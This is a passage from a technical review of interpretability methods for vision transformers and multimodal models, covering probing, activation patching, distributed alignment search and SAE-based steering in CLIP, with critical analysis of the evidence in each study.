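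Jiang then removed one direction after another, refitting each time, to erase as much of the linearly readable information as possible. In Pythia-160M, a language model with 12 blocks and a width of 768, removing one direction lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points on a task about odd and even counts. Removing 256 directions eliminated 71% of the model's accuracy above chance, compared with 2.4% for 256 random directions. A small effect from removing one direction may therefore simply mean that the model has other copies of the information. Jiang tested no vision transformers, but the two-coordinate argument isn't specific to language.

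### Following an edit through later layers

Sanghavi's patching experiment avoids part of the circularity because it edits one layer and reads the result at others. It uses 20 pairs of images with very different depths. In each patch token, Sanghavi replaces only the component along the depth direction with the component from the other image:

$$h'_{\text{src}} = h_{\text{src}} - (h_{\text{src}} \cdot \hat w_L)\,\hat w_L + (h_{\text{dst}} \cdot \hat w_L)\,\hat w_L$$

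Here $\hat w_L$ is the direction of the probe at layer $L$. The "source" image receives the edit and the "destination" image supplies the new value, which is the reverse of the usual labels. The score measures how far the outputs of the depth probes at later layers move toward the destination's depth, and it equals 1 at the edited layer by construction.

| Edited layer | One block later | Two blocks later | Four blocks later | After block 12 |
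|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | 0.050 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.535 | 0.323 | 0.166 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.399 | 0.181 | 0.181 |
| 11 | 0.483 | – | – | 0.483 |

After one block, 76% of an edit at layer 8 survives, compared with 12% of an edit at layer 1. In the last column, an edit at layer 1 has passed through eleven blocks and an edit at layer 11 through only one, so the column isn't a like-for-like ranking of the layers' effects on the final representation. Over one block, 48% of an edit at layer 11 survives, which is less than at layer 8 and slightly less than at layer 5.

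Layer 8's lead over layer 5 also shrinks with distance. After four blocks, layer 8 scores 0.181 and layer 5 scores 0.166, an average loss of about 35% per block for both. With 20 image pairs, this difference is too small to choose between them. It is much clearer that layer 1 is worse. Sanghavi interprets the decay as a sign that the model recomputes depth at each layer, but probes that read different directions at different layers could also produce it.

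Patching a single direction can also change the output when the network doesn't normally rely on that direction. Suppose a layer has three units with $h_1 = x$, $h_2 = 0$ and $h_3 = x$, and the network outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The output ignores $h_1$, and $h_2$ never varies. Copying the component along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from an input with the value $x'$ adds $(x' - x)/2$ to both $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the output becomes $(x' - x) + x = x'$. The direction seems to control the stored value, but the network normally relies only on $h_3$.

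*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion and recommends repeating the patch without the part of the direction that does not affect the output. Another check is to replace the whole activation at the same place. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes a case from the earlier paper where patching one direction reduced a logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire feed-forward output changed it by only 8%. An unusual pathway may be good enough for someone who only wants to change the output, but it is a poor guide to how the model normally processes the property, and its side effects are harder to predict.

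The more basic limit of Sanghavi's results is that the experiments measure effects only with a depth probe. They don't measure whether the predicted class changes, so they establish neither strong nor selective control of the output. Ding's work on PixArt-α, a text-to-image transformer, shows how large the gap between changing a probe's result and controlling the output can be. Removing the viewing-direction plane at block 6 raised the error of a separate probe at block 7 from 7° to 37°. Removing six other directions with at least as much variance raised it only to 9°. Later blocks clearly depend on the plane to encode viewing direction.

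But when Ding set the plane to a viewing direction 90° or 180° from the original throughout image generation, the generated view turned by at most 7°. Instead, the material of the spheres, their shadows and the texture of the ground changed. Ding attributes this to the edit reaching only the tokens of the two objects, while the floor, shadows and background largely determine the viewpoint.

At layer 18 of a large DINOv2 model, Li and colleagues shuffled the part of each patch token that their probe used to tell which patches belong together. The model's own training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675, and the overlap between predicted and true regions in image segmentation fell from 44% to 39%, even with newly trained segmentation layers. This is better evidence that the information matters, although they don't claim to have shown a causal link between object binding and performance on later tasks.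 They ran the test at only one layer, near where the probe performed best, so it doesn't show whether shuffling at another layer would have had a larger effect.

### Six patching experiments on a counting model

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with the model's predictions. They fine-tuned a base-size classifier with 32-pixel patches to count black shapes, from one to ten. The shapes were squares that filled one patch and rectangles that filled three, aligned with the patch grid. They made 100 images for each count and used three quarters of them for training. The model reached 100% accuracy on the training and test images.

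In the main example, one image contains object A (a square) and object B (a rectangle), and the other contains only A. Huang and Chang copied complete token vectors between the two runs, one layer at a time:

| Tokens copied | Copied from | Copied into | Prediction changes | Layers where this works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object B | two-object image | one-object image | from 1 to 2 | early |
| Empty patches at B's position | one-object image | two-object image | from 2 to 1 | early |
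| Object A | two-object image | one-object image | from 1 to 2 | middle |
| Object A | one-object image | two-object image | from 2 to 1 | middle |
| CLS token | two-object image | one-object image | from 1 to 2 | final |
| CLS token | one-object image | two-object image | from 2 to 1 | final |

The early-layer result is expected, since copying B's tokens effectively adds the object to the other image. The middle-layer result is more surprising because copying object A's tokens changes the count, even though A is present in both images and looks the same in each. By that depth, A's tokens must have picked up information about the rest of the image. Editing them to change one object could therefore also change a property of the whole scene, which makes them risky to use for selective control.

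Larger examples show that the information is imprecise. In one, Huang and Chang copied tokens from an image with a rectangle and three squares into an image with only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's tokens changed the prediction from 1 to 2 at layers 6 to 8 but had no effect from layer 9 on. Copying one square's tokens as well raised the prediction to 3 at layers 6 and 7, but adding a second square's tokens never raised it to 4. Huang and Chang number their layers from zero, so these "middle" layers are roughly blocks 7 to 9, on the border between middle and late.

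They then trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens. Accuracy was low for all tokens in the early layers. In the middle layers, it rose sharply to above 90% for the CLS token, but copying that token there still did not change the prediction. Accuracy for the object patches rose more slowly and passed 90% only in the final layers, where copying them had no effect. A researcher who chose layers by probe accuracy would therefore edit the CLS token too early and the object patches too late.

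Part of this mismatch is easy to explain. In the early layers, the probe is trained to predict the total count, while the patching experiment changes whether one object is present. A probe for "this patch is black" would presumably work there from the start. After the last block, patch tokens can't affect the output. These explanations don't cover two cases in the middle layers. Patching the tokens of object A changes the prediction, although probes decode the count from them poorly, and the CLS token contains the count but doesn't yet determine the answer.

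To explain the CLS result, Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that later attention steps keep writing information from the patches into the CLS token, so the target image's patches can restore the original count after a middle-layer swap. On this account, little more patch information reaches the token in the final layers, so a token swapped there determines the output.

The evidence comes from one trained model, very simple synthetic images and 20 image pairs. The experiments also replace whole tokens, which changes every property stored in them, so they show where tokens have influence but not where a single feature can be changed on its own. A similar sequence appears in larger systems. *Getting to the Point* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that replacing the image tokens in the earlier layers of the language model changed the answers to counting questions,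 while replacing them in the last layers did not.

The order in which tokens become readable may be less general across models. When *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) probed a large CLIP model for ImageNet classes, the CLS token did worse than ordinary patch tokens in the middle layers and overtook them only near the last layer, whereas in the counting model it was ahead by the middle layers.

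### Choosing a layer from a probe curve

The gap between the best layer for reading a property and the best layer for steering it varies in size and direction, so researchers can't correct for it with a fixed offset. In the counting model, object patches affect the prediction before the count becomes easy to read from them, and the CLS token affects it only afterwards. In Pythia-160M, Jiang's probe for bracket nesting depth performed best at layer 11, but removing the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) cites earlier work on language models in which steering a model's inferences about its user worked only after the best layer for probing.

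In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared probing and steering across the layers of three language models that also accept images and sound. They added emotion directions to the activations, scaled to the activations' size at each layer, and measured the emotion of the generated text. In a 28-layer Qwen model, the probe did best at layer 27 and steering at layer 20. In another model, steering did best at a later layer than the probe. The paper's headline figure, that steering is 26 times as effective at the better layers, compares an edit at four layers with an edit at one. Steering a single layer raised the probability of joy by 0.152 at layer 18 and by 0.021 at layer 27, where a random direction had nearly the same effect. With only 30 prompts, the 95% interval for layer 18 just includes zero.

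Probe accuracy sometimes doesn't single out any layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports perfect probe accuracy at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model for images and text, even though an intervention had by far the most effect around layer 5. A probe restricted to the direction of the intervention was also perfect at layer 5, but it worked well throughout the first 16 layers, so it could only narrow the search to those layers.

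A probe is still useful for steering because it supplies a direction to try. If it does no better than a probe on a model with random weights, there is little reason to trust that direction, even at a layer where copying whole tokens would change the output. Probe accuracy is also a poor way to rank the layers where the probe clearly beats that baseline. In Sanghavi's model, depth is equally readable at layers 5 and 8, so choosing between them for steering would require changing the activations along the depth direction at each layer and measuring the effect on the class scores.

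## Swapping one property at a time: shape and colour

Huang and Chang copied whole tokens between images. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) swapped only the shape or only the colour of simple objects. In CLIP and DINOv2 models, they could change either property without disturbing the other, but only in the early layers.

### Two same-different tasks

In the simpler task, called discrimination, each image shows two objects on a white background, and the model classifies them as "same" or "different". The 16 shapes and 16 colours make 256 possible objects, and two objects are the same only if they match in both properties. Pixel values vary randomly around each colour's average, so comparing single pixels doesn't solve the task. Each object fits inside one patch in models with 32-pixel patches, and inside a square of four patches in models with smaller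 ones, so the researchers always know which tokens belong to which object.

The relational task uses four objects in two pairs. The correct answer is "same" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "different" if they match in only one. The model therefore has to determine whether each pair's objects match and then compare the two results.

Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned several base-size models on 6,400 images per task. Their pretraining methods included MAE, in which a model learns to fill in hidden patches, and one model started from random weights. The table gives their accuracy on new images, where guessing would score 50%. For the last column, the researchers tested the models trained on flat shapes, without further training, on rendered scenes of 3D objects on a tabletop.

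| Pretraining | Pretraining images (millions) | Discrimination | Relational task | Rendered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| DINO | 1.28 | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| MAE | 1.28 | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| None | – | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

### Distributed alignment search

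The researchers looked for the part of a token that holds colour or shape using distributed alignment search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The method starts from a causal model, a short hypothesis about the steps of the computation. For discrimination, the steps are to extract each object's shape and colour, compare the two shapes and the two colours, and answer "same" if both match. This hypothesis implies how the answer would change if one object had a different colour. The search then looks for a subspace (a set of directions in activation space) that produces this change when its contents are moved from one image to another.

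The search needs a rotation because properties rarely line up with single coordinates. Suppose a token has only two coordinates, and the model stores colour along (0.6, 0.8) and shape along (−0.8, 0.6). An object with colour 5 and shape 10 has the vector (−5, 10), and an object with colour 10 and shape −5 has (10, 5). Replacing the first object's first coordinate with the second object's gives (10, 10), which has colour 14 and shape −2, so both properties have changed. If we rotate the vectors first, so that colour and shape become the coordinates, we can copy the colour alone. Rotating back gives (−2, 14), which has the second object's colour, 10, and the first object's shape, 10.

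In the real models, the search learns a rotation matrix $R$ and a mask $m$ that contains a 1 for each rotated coordinate to swap and a 0 for each one to keep:

$$h' = R^{\top}\big[(1-m)\odot R\,h_{\text{base}} + m \odot R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

Here $h_{\text{base}}$ is the token that receives the edit, $h_{\text{source}}$ supplies the new value, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. In the original method, researchers chose the number of swapped dimensions by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) made that number learnable, and Lepori and colleagues do something similar. Their mask entries start as fractions and gradually become 0 or 1, and a penalty discourages large subspaces. They keep the vision transformer's own weights fixed. They ran a separate search for each property at each layer, trained on 2,000 image pairs, and tested the result on a separate set of pairs.

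Suppose the base image contains an orange cross and a brown cross, and the source image contains a brown star and a green ring. The correct answer for both images is "different". The edit moves the colour part of the brown star into the orange cross. If it moves only colour, the model's internal representation of the base image now has two brown crosses, and the answer should become "same". If it also moves the shape, the objects are a brown star and a brown cross, and the answer stays "different". Copying the source image's overall answer would also give "different".

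Swaps that should change the answer from "same" to "different" are easier to pass. If the base image contains two brown crosses and the edit should make one of them orange, the correct new answer is "different", but an edit that also changes the shape or damages the token would produce it too. If both directions are equally common, an edit that ruins the object scores 50%. An edit with no effect scores 0%, because every swap is supposed to change the answer. Only scores well above 50% show that the edit is selective.

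The test is stricter in models that spread each object over four patches. During training, the researchers shuffled the four source patches, so the top-right patch of one object might receive the contents of the bottom-left patch of another. This can work only if every patch token holds information about the whole object. A single patch shows the object's colour but only a quarter of its shape, so attention must already have spread the shape information across the object's patches.

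### Where the swaps work

Swapping either shape or colour succeeded in the early layers of CLIP in both tasks, and DINOv2 gave similar results. CLIP's scores were at chance or worse from layer 5 on (the sixth block, since Lepori and colleagues number layers from zero). DINO, MAE, the ImageNet model and the model without pretraining all showed less disentanglement.

In a control experiment, the researchers took the swapped contents from the wrong object in the source image. These swaps did no better than chance, so the successful swaps depend on information about a particular object, not on something all the tokens share.

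In the relational task, scores stayed near 50% even in deeper layers, but this probably doesn't indicate partial control. Some source images have the opposite answer to the base image. An edit can get those cases right by copying the source image's overall answer, but doing so gives the wrong result in the other cases.

Lepori and colleagues explain the early limit by what the attention heads do at each depth. They scored each head by how much attention goes from an object's patches to patches outside that object. In the first six layers of CLIP, most heads are local, meaning their attention stays mainly within the object. From around layer 6, most are global. They call the earlier layers the perceptual stage, in which the model builds a representation of each object, and the later layers the relational stage, in which it compares the objects. Vision transformers tend to shift from local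 to global attention with depth, but this analysis defines "local" by the object instead of by distance.

| Result for CLIP with 16-pixel patches | Layer in the paper | Block |
|---|---|---|
| Invented shape and colour vectors work best | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| Attention within an object peaks | 3 | 4 |
| Shape and colour swaps fall to chance or below | 5 onward | 6 onward |
| Attention between two objects in a pair peaks (discrimination) | 6 | 7 |
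| Attention between two objects in a pair peaks (relational task) | 5 | 6 |
| Changing a pair's "same" or "different" result works best | 5 | 6 |

In the discrimination task, the swaps stop working before attention between the objects peaks. The model has probably begun comparing the objects before layer 6, since attention between them increases steadily through the earlier layers. If the whole comparison took place at layer 6, an edit just before it should still change the answer. Some information may also have moved elsewhere, since attention from the objects to a set of background patches starts to rise around layer 4. The boundary at layer 6 is therefore approximate because the change is gradual, and the last useful layer for an edit comes somewhat earlier.

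The two stages are much less clear in some of the other models. They appear loosely in the ImageNet model, but DINO and MAE mix local and global heads throughout, and the discrimination model trained from random weights has almost no local heads. Lepori and colleagues suspect that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the training objective, because CLIP and DINOv2 saw by far the most images. With only five pretrained models that differ in both respects, the comparison can't separate the two explanations. MAE reached 98.0% on discrimination without the two stages, so they aren't necessary for that simpler task.

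### New colours and abstract relations

The swaps use colours and shapes that the model has already seen, so it could have memorized which of the 256 objects match. To test this, Lepori and colleagues put invented vectors into the subspaces they had found. For an image with two objects of the same shape but different colours, they placed the same new vector in the colour subspace of both objects and checked whether the answer changed to "same". To test the opposite change, they gave two matching objects different new vectors.

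This worked best with vectors made by adding the contents of two real objects, and somewhat less well with vectors made by averaging them. Vectors drawn one dimension at a time from the range of values found in real objects had limited success, and random vectors had none. The comparison therefore works for some vectors outside a fixed list of colours and shapes, but not for arbitrary ones. The ranking isn't entirely fair, because the sums and averages keep the differences between an object's four patches, while the other two methods put the same vector into all four.

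Whether a pair matches is another property that a researcher can change in the relational task. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear probe to read this property from the tokens of each pair, which gave them a "same" direction and a "different" direction. In CLIP, adding the "different" direction to a matching pair at layer 5 reliably changed the model's final answer. Adding the direction that agreed with the pair's existing relation had little effect. The edit quickly stopped working after layer 5, although the probe remained highly accurate in every later layer. The same edits worked very well in DINOv2 but much less well in DINO, MAE and the ImageNet model.

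The best layer to intervene on therefore depends on the property, even within one network and one task. In CLIP's relational model, an object's colour can be changed selectively in the early layers, while the result of comparing two objects is easiest to change at layer 5, where colour swaps no longer work.

### Disentanglement and unseen combinations

A model that stores shape and colour separately should handle new combinations of them better. To test this, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned the models again with only two colours per shape, or 32 of the 256 combinations. They measured disentanglement as swap accuracy at the best layer, averaged over shape and colour. Models with higher disentanglement scores were more accurate on familiar combinations, unseen combinations, and entirely new shapes and colours.

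This correlation covers at most six models, and much of it may reflect how good each model is overall. In the discrimination task, every pretrained model did at least as well on unseen combinations as on familiar ones, so disentanglement had no loss to prevent. The relational task is more informative, because accuracy fell from 92.3% on familiar combinations to 84.0% on unseen ones in the ImageNet model and from 94.7% to 85.2% in DINO, but stayed at about 98% in CLIP. Lepori and colleagues also point out that some images used to train the swaps contained the unseen combinations, which makes the correlation less surprising.

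Their training experiment is stronger evidence because it changes disentanglement directly. They added two objectives when training models from random weights on the 32 combinations. One rewarded layer 3 representations in which shape could be read from one half of each token's coordinates and colour from the other. The other encouraged attention first within objects, then between objects and, in the relational task, finally between pairs.

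| Extra objective | Discrimination, familiar | Discrimination, unseen | Relational, familiar | Relational, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5% | 76.0% | 50.1% | 50.0% |
| Separate shape and colour | 94.6% | 86.1% | 54.4% | 54.1% |
| Attention in stages | 93.9% | 92.3% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Both | – | – | 94.1% | 77.4% |

Separating shape and colour clearly helps, but in the discrimination task the attention objective led to better results on unseen combinations, even though it isn't defined in terms of shape or colour. In the relational task, neither objective was enough alone.

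*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that, under standard training and its definition of generalization, a model can handle unseen combinations of concepts only if its representation is a sum of separate parts, one per concept, at right angles to each other. CLIP, SigLIP (also trained on images and captions) and DINO have this structure only partly, and how much of it they have correlates with their performance on unseen combinations.

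### The dispute over subspace searches

Distributed alignment search rewards any subspace that changes the answer in the right way. It could therefore find one that works through a route the model doesn't normally use, as in the three-unit network that outputs $2h_2 + h_3$. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes such a misleading direction as the sum of two others:

$$v = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}})$$

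In the three-unit network, these are $h_1$, which varies but doesn't affect the output, and $h_2$, which can affect the output but normally doesn't vary.

The paper argues that the inside of a feed-forward network is especially prone to this problem. In a base-size vision transformer, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions there can vary without affecting the network's output. The paper considers the residual stream safer and gives an example of a successful search there.

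In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several of the method's developers, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as real facts about how a network can represent information. They also criticize the earlier paper's check, which drops the part of the direction that doesn't affect the output. Both sides agree that $h_3$ carries the value in the three-unit network, but removing the ineffective part of the $h_3$ direction leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the check would reject the correct answer.

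That figure depends on whether we rescale the remaining part, a vector shorter than one unit, to unit length. If we do, the patch has its full effect again. The misleading direction also passes the check if we rescale it, and it keeps 40% of its effect if we don't. The check therefore can't identify the correct direction in this small network either way, though networks with more than one output may behave differently.

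The two sides agree more about where the method works. Wu and colleagues searched GPT-2 for a subspace that encodes a name's position in a sentence. Swapping the subspace they found produced the predicted answer in 70% of cases in the residual stream but only 4% inside a feed-forward network, close to the earlier paper's figures. They recommend training on many pairs and testing on new ones, and object that one of the earlier paper's experiments fitted a direction to a single pair of facts.

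Lepori and colleagues follow this advice by editing the residual stream and testing on separate image pairs. Their wrong-object control is less relevant to this dispute, because a disconnected direction that carries colour would also need the right source object. The control would therefore fail whether or not the model normally uses the subspace. Either way, the swaps directly test whether shape stays intact when colour changes.

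Swapping a large subspace doesn't guarantee the intended change, either. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) searched two versions of a language model for subspaces that encode the carried digit in addition problems. The subspaces it found covered just over half of all dimensions, yet swapping them gave the exact predicted answer in only 1.6% of new problems for one version and 12.5% for the other.

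The method becomes too flexible if an arbitrary non-linear function replaces the rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such functions can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, non-linear functions reached 100% swap accuracy on a language model with random weights. Rotations are linear, so this result doesn't undermine the shape and colour experiments.

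Restricting swaps to linear functions affects what a comparison between layers can show. In an equality task from the original work on the method, the first layer was the easiest to match to the algorithm, but this advantage disappeared when Sutter and colleagues allowed non-linear functions. A layer where linear swaps fail may therefore still hold the property in a non-linear form. Failed swaps from layer 5 on don't prove that colour has disappeared from the object tokens, although colour held in a non-linear form is little help to someone who wants to steer by adding a vector.

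### Fine-tuning, photographs and later work

All the swaps took place in models fine-tuned to compare shape and colour. This training favours keeping the two properties separate, so the original CLIP may be less disentangled than its fine-tuned version. Fine-tuning can't fully explain the disentanglement, because the models had the same training on this task and still differed in how disentangled they were. Running the swaps on the original models would need a different measure of success, since they don't output "same" or "different".

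The binary answer also can't show small side effects, because the model may still classify the objects as the same if a colour swap slightly alters the shape. The experiments measure only shape and colour, and objects in photographs don't fit neatly into known patches. Lepori and colleagues repeated the attention analysis on the rendered scenes, though not the swaps. CLIP and DINOv2 both showed the two stages there, but DINOv2 was no more accurate than chance, so having the stages doesn't ensure that a model can handle more realistic images.

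Later work has mostly extended the idea of two stages instead of repeating the swaps. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) studied models that take images and text and have to choose between a picture with familiar objects and one with a familiar pattern. In two Qwen models, similarity between objects dominated the early layers, and similarity between patterns overtook it about 30% or 45% of the way through. In a Gemma model, switching off three attention heads reduced the share of pattern matches among direct answers from 100% to 50%, the level of guessing. These depths refer to layers of the combined model, so they don't translate into layers of a CLIP image encoder.

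*Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) examines the image encoder more directly. It passed the outputs of different vision transformer layers to a language model and found that attributes became recognizable in earlier layers than the object's meaning did. However, the component connecting the two models may have adapted to the last vision layer during training, which could make earlier layers look less informative than they are.

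It may not be possible at any layer to swap some properties of an object by changing only its own tokens. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models on the left-to-right order of coloured squares. Copying the squares' image tokens reliably changed the answer only when the strips of background around them were copied too, because the vision encoder had spread information about order across those background patches.

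## Amplifying single features in CLIP

Lepori and colleagues had to fine-tune their models before they could score a swap. CLIP doesn't need this fine-tuning because any list of words can serve as its possible answers. Joseph and colleagues used CLIP to test SAE features one at a time, amplifying each feature and recording which words became more probable.

### The steerability score

The test uses a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which CLIP's text encoder converts into embeddings. For each image $i$, a softmax (the exponential formula that CLIP also uses for classification) turns the dot products between the image embedding and the word embeddings into a probability $P_i(v)$ for every word $v$. The researchers then set one feature $f$ to a chosen strength $s$ at every token, run the remaining blocks, and compute the new probabilities $\tilde P_i(v)$. Over a set of images $I$, they calculate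 two quantities:

$$\Delta P_f(v) = \left|\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\big(\tilde P_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)\right|$$

$$S_f = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v) - P_i(v)\big)^2$$

The first is the average change in each word's probability, and the second is the steerability score. The paper's formula leaves out the sum over words, but its explanation of the score requires it.

Squaring makes the score depend on how many words share the probability. If steering moves all the probability in equal parts to $n$ words that had almost none before, each word gains about $1/n$, and the score is about $n \times (1/n)^2 = 1/n$. That is about 1 for one word, 0.5 for two and 0.1 for ten. Joseph and colleagues call a feature steerable if it scores above 0.10. A feature can also pass if steering it moves 32% of the probability to one word and scatters the rest over thousands of others, because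 $0.32^2 \approx 0.102$.

This arithmetic leaves out the words that lose probability, but the printed formula includes them. If CLIP gave "cat" a probability of 60% before steering and almost none afterwards, that loss alone adds about 0.36. A feature could pass the threshold by making the original answer much less likely, without making any particular word much more likely. How often this happens depends on how concentrated the probabilities were before steering, which Joseph and colleagues don't report.

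Three further measures describe a whole layer with a set of features $F$:

$$S = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} S_f \qquad \#S = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F}\mathbf{1}[S_f > \gamma] \qquad \#C = \sum_{f \in F}\mathbf{1}[S_f > \beta]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $S$ is the average score, and $\#S$ is the share of steerable features, with $\gamma = 0.10$. The average can hide large differences. A layer where one feature in ten scores 1 and the rest score 0 has an average of 0.1, as does a layer where every feature promotes ten words equally.

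$\#C$ is meant to measure concept coverage, or how much of the vocabulary steering can reach. The formula counts features that pass a second, higher threshold $\beta$, but the results give the number of different words that features reach. This number can be much smaller because several features may promote the same word.

### How many features pass

Joseph and colleagues set the strength to 150 after finding that larger values changed nothing further. At that strength, a "dragon" feature moves almost all the probability to one word. Other features spread it over hundreds or thousands of words, and some have little effect.

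In the deeper layers, 10% to 15% of features are typically steerable. At layer 11, 1,322 of the 12,000 features sampled from a penalty-trained SAE (11%) were steerable, about 100 of them "perfectly" so. If the sample is representative, about 5,400 of the SAE's 49,152 features are steerable.

Single neurons pass at a similar rate, but there are only 768 of them. In a sample of a quarter of the features and a quarter of the neurons at layer 11, the features reached about 550 words and the neurons about 50. This comparison is the basis for the paper's claim that features cover more than ten times as many concepts.

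The features' advantage seems to come mostly from having more directions to try. A quarter of the neurons is 192, so they reached roughly one word per four neurons, compared with one per 22 features. Some of this gap is unavoidable because a larger set will reach the same words repeatedly, but the result doesn't show that a typical feature controls the output better than a typical neuron. Joseph and colleagues compare the features only with neurons. Testing 12,000 random directions would show how much of the coverage depends on what the SAE learned.

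The paper also plots concept coverage at each layer for both features and neurons. The tenfold advantage it highlights is at layer 11, which is an unusual place to measure steerability.

### Steering after the last block

Layer 11 comes after all twelve blocks, so an edit there can change CLIP's output only through the CLS token. The remaining steps are layer normalisation and the final linear map, written here as $W$:

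$$e = W\,\mathrm{LN}\big(x_{\text{CLS}} + (s - f(x_{\text{CLS}}))\,n\big)$$

Here $n$ is the feature's direction and $e$ is the image embedding before CLIP compares it with the text. No attention or feed-forward step processes the edit, so steering at this point is close to adding a fixed direction to the final embedding.

Amplifying a feature at high strength comes close to replacing the embedding. Suppose, for illustration, that the rest of the CLS token has length 15 and is at right angles to the feature direction $n$. At a strength of 15, the cosine between the edited token and $n$ is 0.71. At 150 it is 0.995, and layer normalisation then removes the difference in length. The embedding is then almost the same for every image, which would explain why strengths above 150 made no further difference.

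If this is right, one could predict the score at layer 11 fairly well without any images, by passing $n$ through the last two steps and checking which word embeddings lie nearby. A high score would show that the direction lines up with a word in the vocabulary, but not that CLIP uses the feature when it processes a photograph. Someone could work backwards from the text embedding of "dragon" to build a direction that scores close to 1, whether or not the model uses it. This is an inference from the architecture, and Joseph and colleagues don't test it.

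The embedding also doesn't need to move very close to a word for that word to get most of the probability. At CLIP's maximum logit scale of 100, if 4,999 other words all have the same cosine similarity to the embedding, a word whose similarity is 0.085 higher gets half the probability, and one whose similarity is 0.13 higher gets 99%.

A high score at an earlier layer would be stronger evidence of control, because later blocks would have to carry the edit to the output. But comparing layers at a single strength of 150 could be misleading, because the length of the token vectors can vary with depth. The same strength may be a moderate push at one layer and an overwhelming one at another. Joseph and colleagues note that the strength needed may also differ between SAEs and models. In their emotion experiments, Wang and colleagues accounted for differences between layers by scaling each edit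 to the size of the activations at that layer.

Adding a vector with a very large norm to every token at an early layer probably also makes the tokens nearly identical after layer normalisation, leaving the next attention step with little information about which patch contains what. The output may then reflect how the model handles an input unlike its training data. Joseph and colleagues acknowledge this possibility when they discuss features with diffuse effects.

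### Strength without selectivity

An edit with a perfect score is almost the opposite of selective. If a photograph shows a dog on a beach and steering moves all the probability to "dragon", both "dog" and "beach" fall to zero, so the edit has replaced the answer instead of changing one property of the scene. Even a perfectly selective edit would lower the probabilities of some other words, because the probabilities must sum to one. A better test of selectivity would use moderate strengths and check whether CLIP could still tell the dog from a cat and the beach from a street. When Joseph and colleagues removed features from the same family of dictionaries, they got their best results at layers before the last one.

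The vocabulary can also make a coherent feature score badly. One feature promotes "sand", "desert", "beach", "ground" and "shell", among other words, and its score is low because these approximate words share the probability. Joseph and colleagues believe that the right word for the feature is missing from the list.

They suggest that a larger vocabulary could help, but it could also lower some scores. For example, adding "wyvern" and "drake" to the list might split the dragon feature's probability among three words and lower its score from about 1 to about 0.33, even though the image model had not changed.

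The score also ignores whether the promoted words are related, as Joseph and colleagues admit. A feature that equally promotes "carrot" and "organization" scores 0.5, as would one that equally promotes "dragon" and "dragons". In a milder case from their plots, a "tree" feature and an "apache" feature have similar scores, but the first promotes words for trees while the second promotes words such as "aircraft", "aviation" and "rescue".

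As a remedy, they propose measuring how far the promoted words lie from the average word embedding $\mu_V$, weighted by probability:

$$D_f = \sum_{v} P(v \mid f)\,\lVert v - \mu_V \rVert$$

They report that this correlates with their impression of which features have a single meaning. However, they justify the formula by assuming that word embeddings are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, where $\mu_V$ is close to zero. Every word is then at a distance of about 1 from the average, so $D_f$ is about 1 for every feature. The formula would have to compare the promoted words with each other to detect unrelated ones.

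### Other meanings of steering

Two more studies steer image models with SAEs, but they define success differently. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues, 2025) evaluates single features by the text or images that a larger system generates. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) strengthens many features together and measures whether CLIP classifies images more accurately.

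| | Joseph and colleagues | Kulkarni and colleagues (text experiments) | Chatzoudis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | one feature, set to 150 | one feature, set to 50 | all active features, scaled up together |
| Main layer | after 12 of 12 blocks | after 23 of 24 blocks | after 12 of 12 blocks |
| Measure | concentration of changes over 5,000 words | similarity between a one-word answer and the feature's label | classification accuracy |
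| Main result | 11% of sampled features pass | 19% of features are above average in both interpretability and steerability | accuracy rises by 0.9 to 4.1 points |

The percentages in the last row aren't comparable, and none of them measures how well an edit preserves the rest of the image.

### Concept bottleneck SAEs

Kulkarni and colleagues worked with LLaVA, which answers questions about an image by passing CLIP's patch tokens to a language model. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features at layer 22 of a 24-block CLIP model. To test a feature, they gave LLaVA a plain white image, set the feature to 50 at every token, and asked for one word describing what the image shows.

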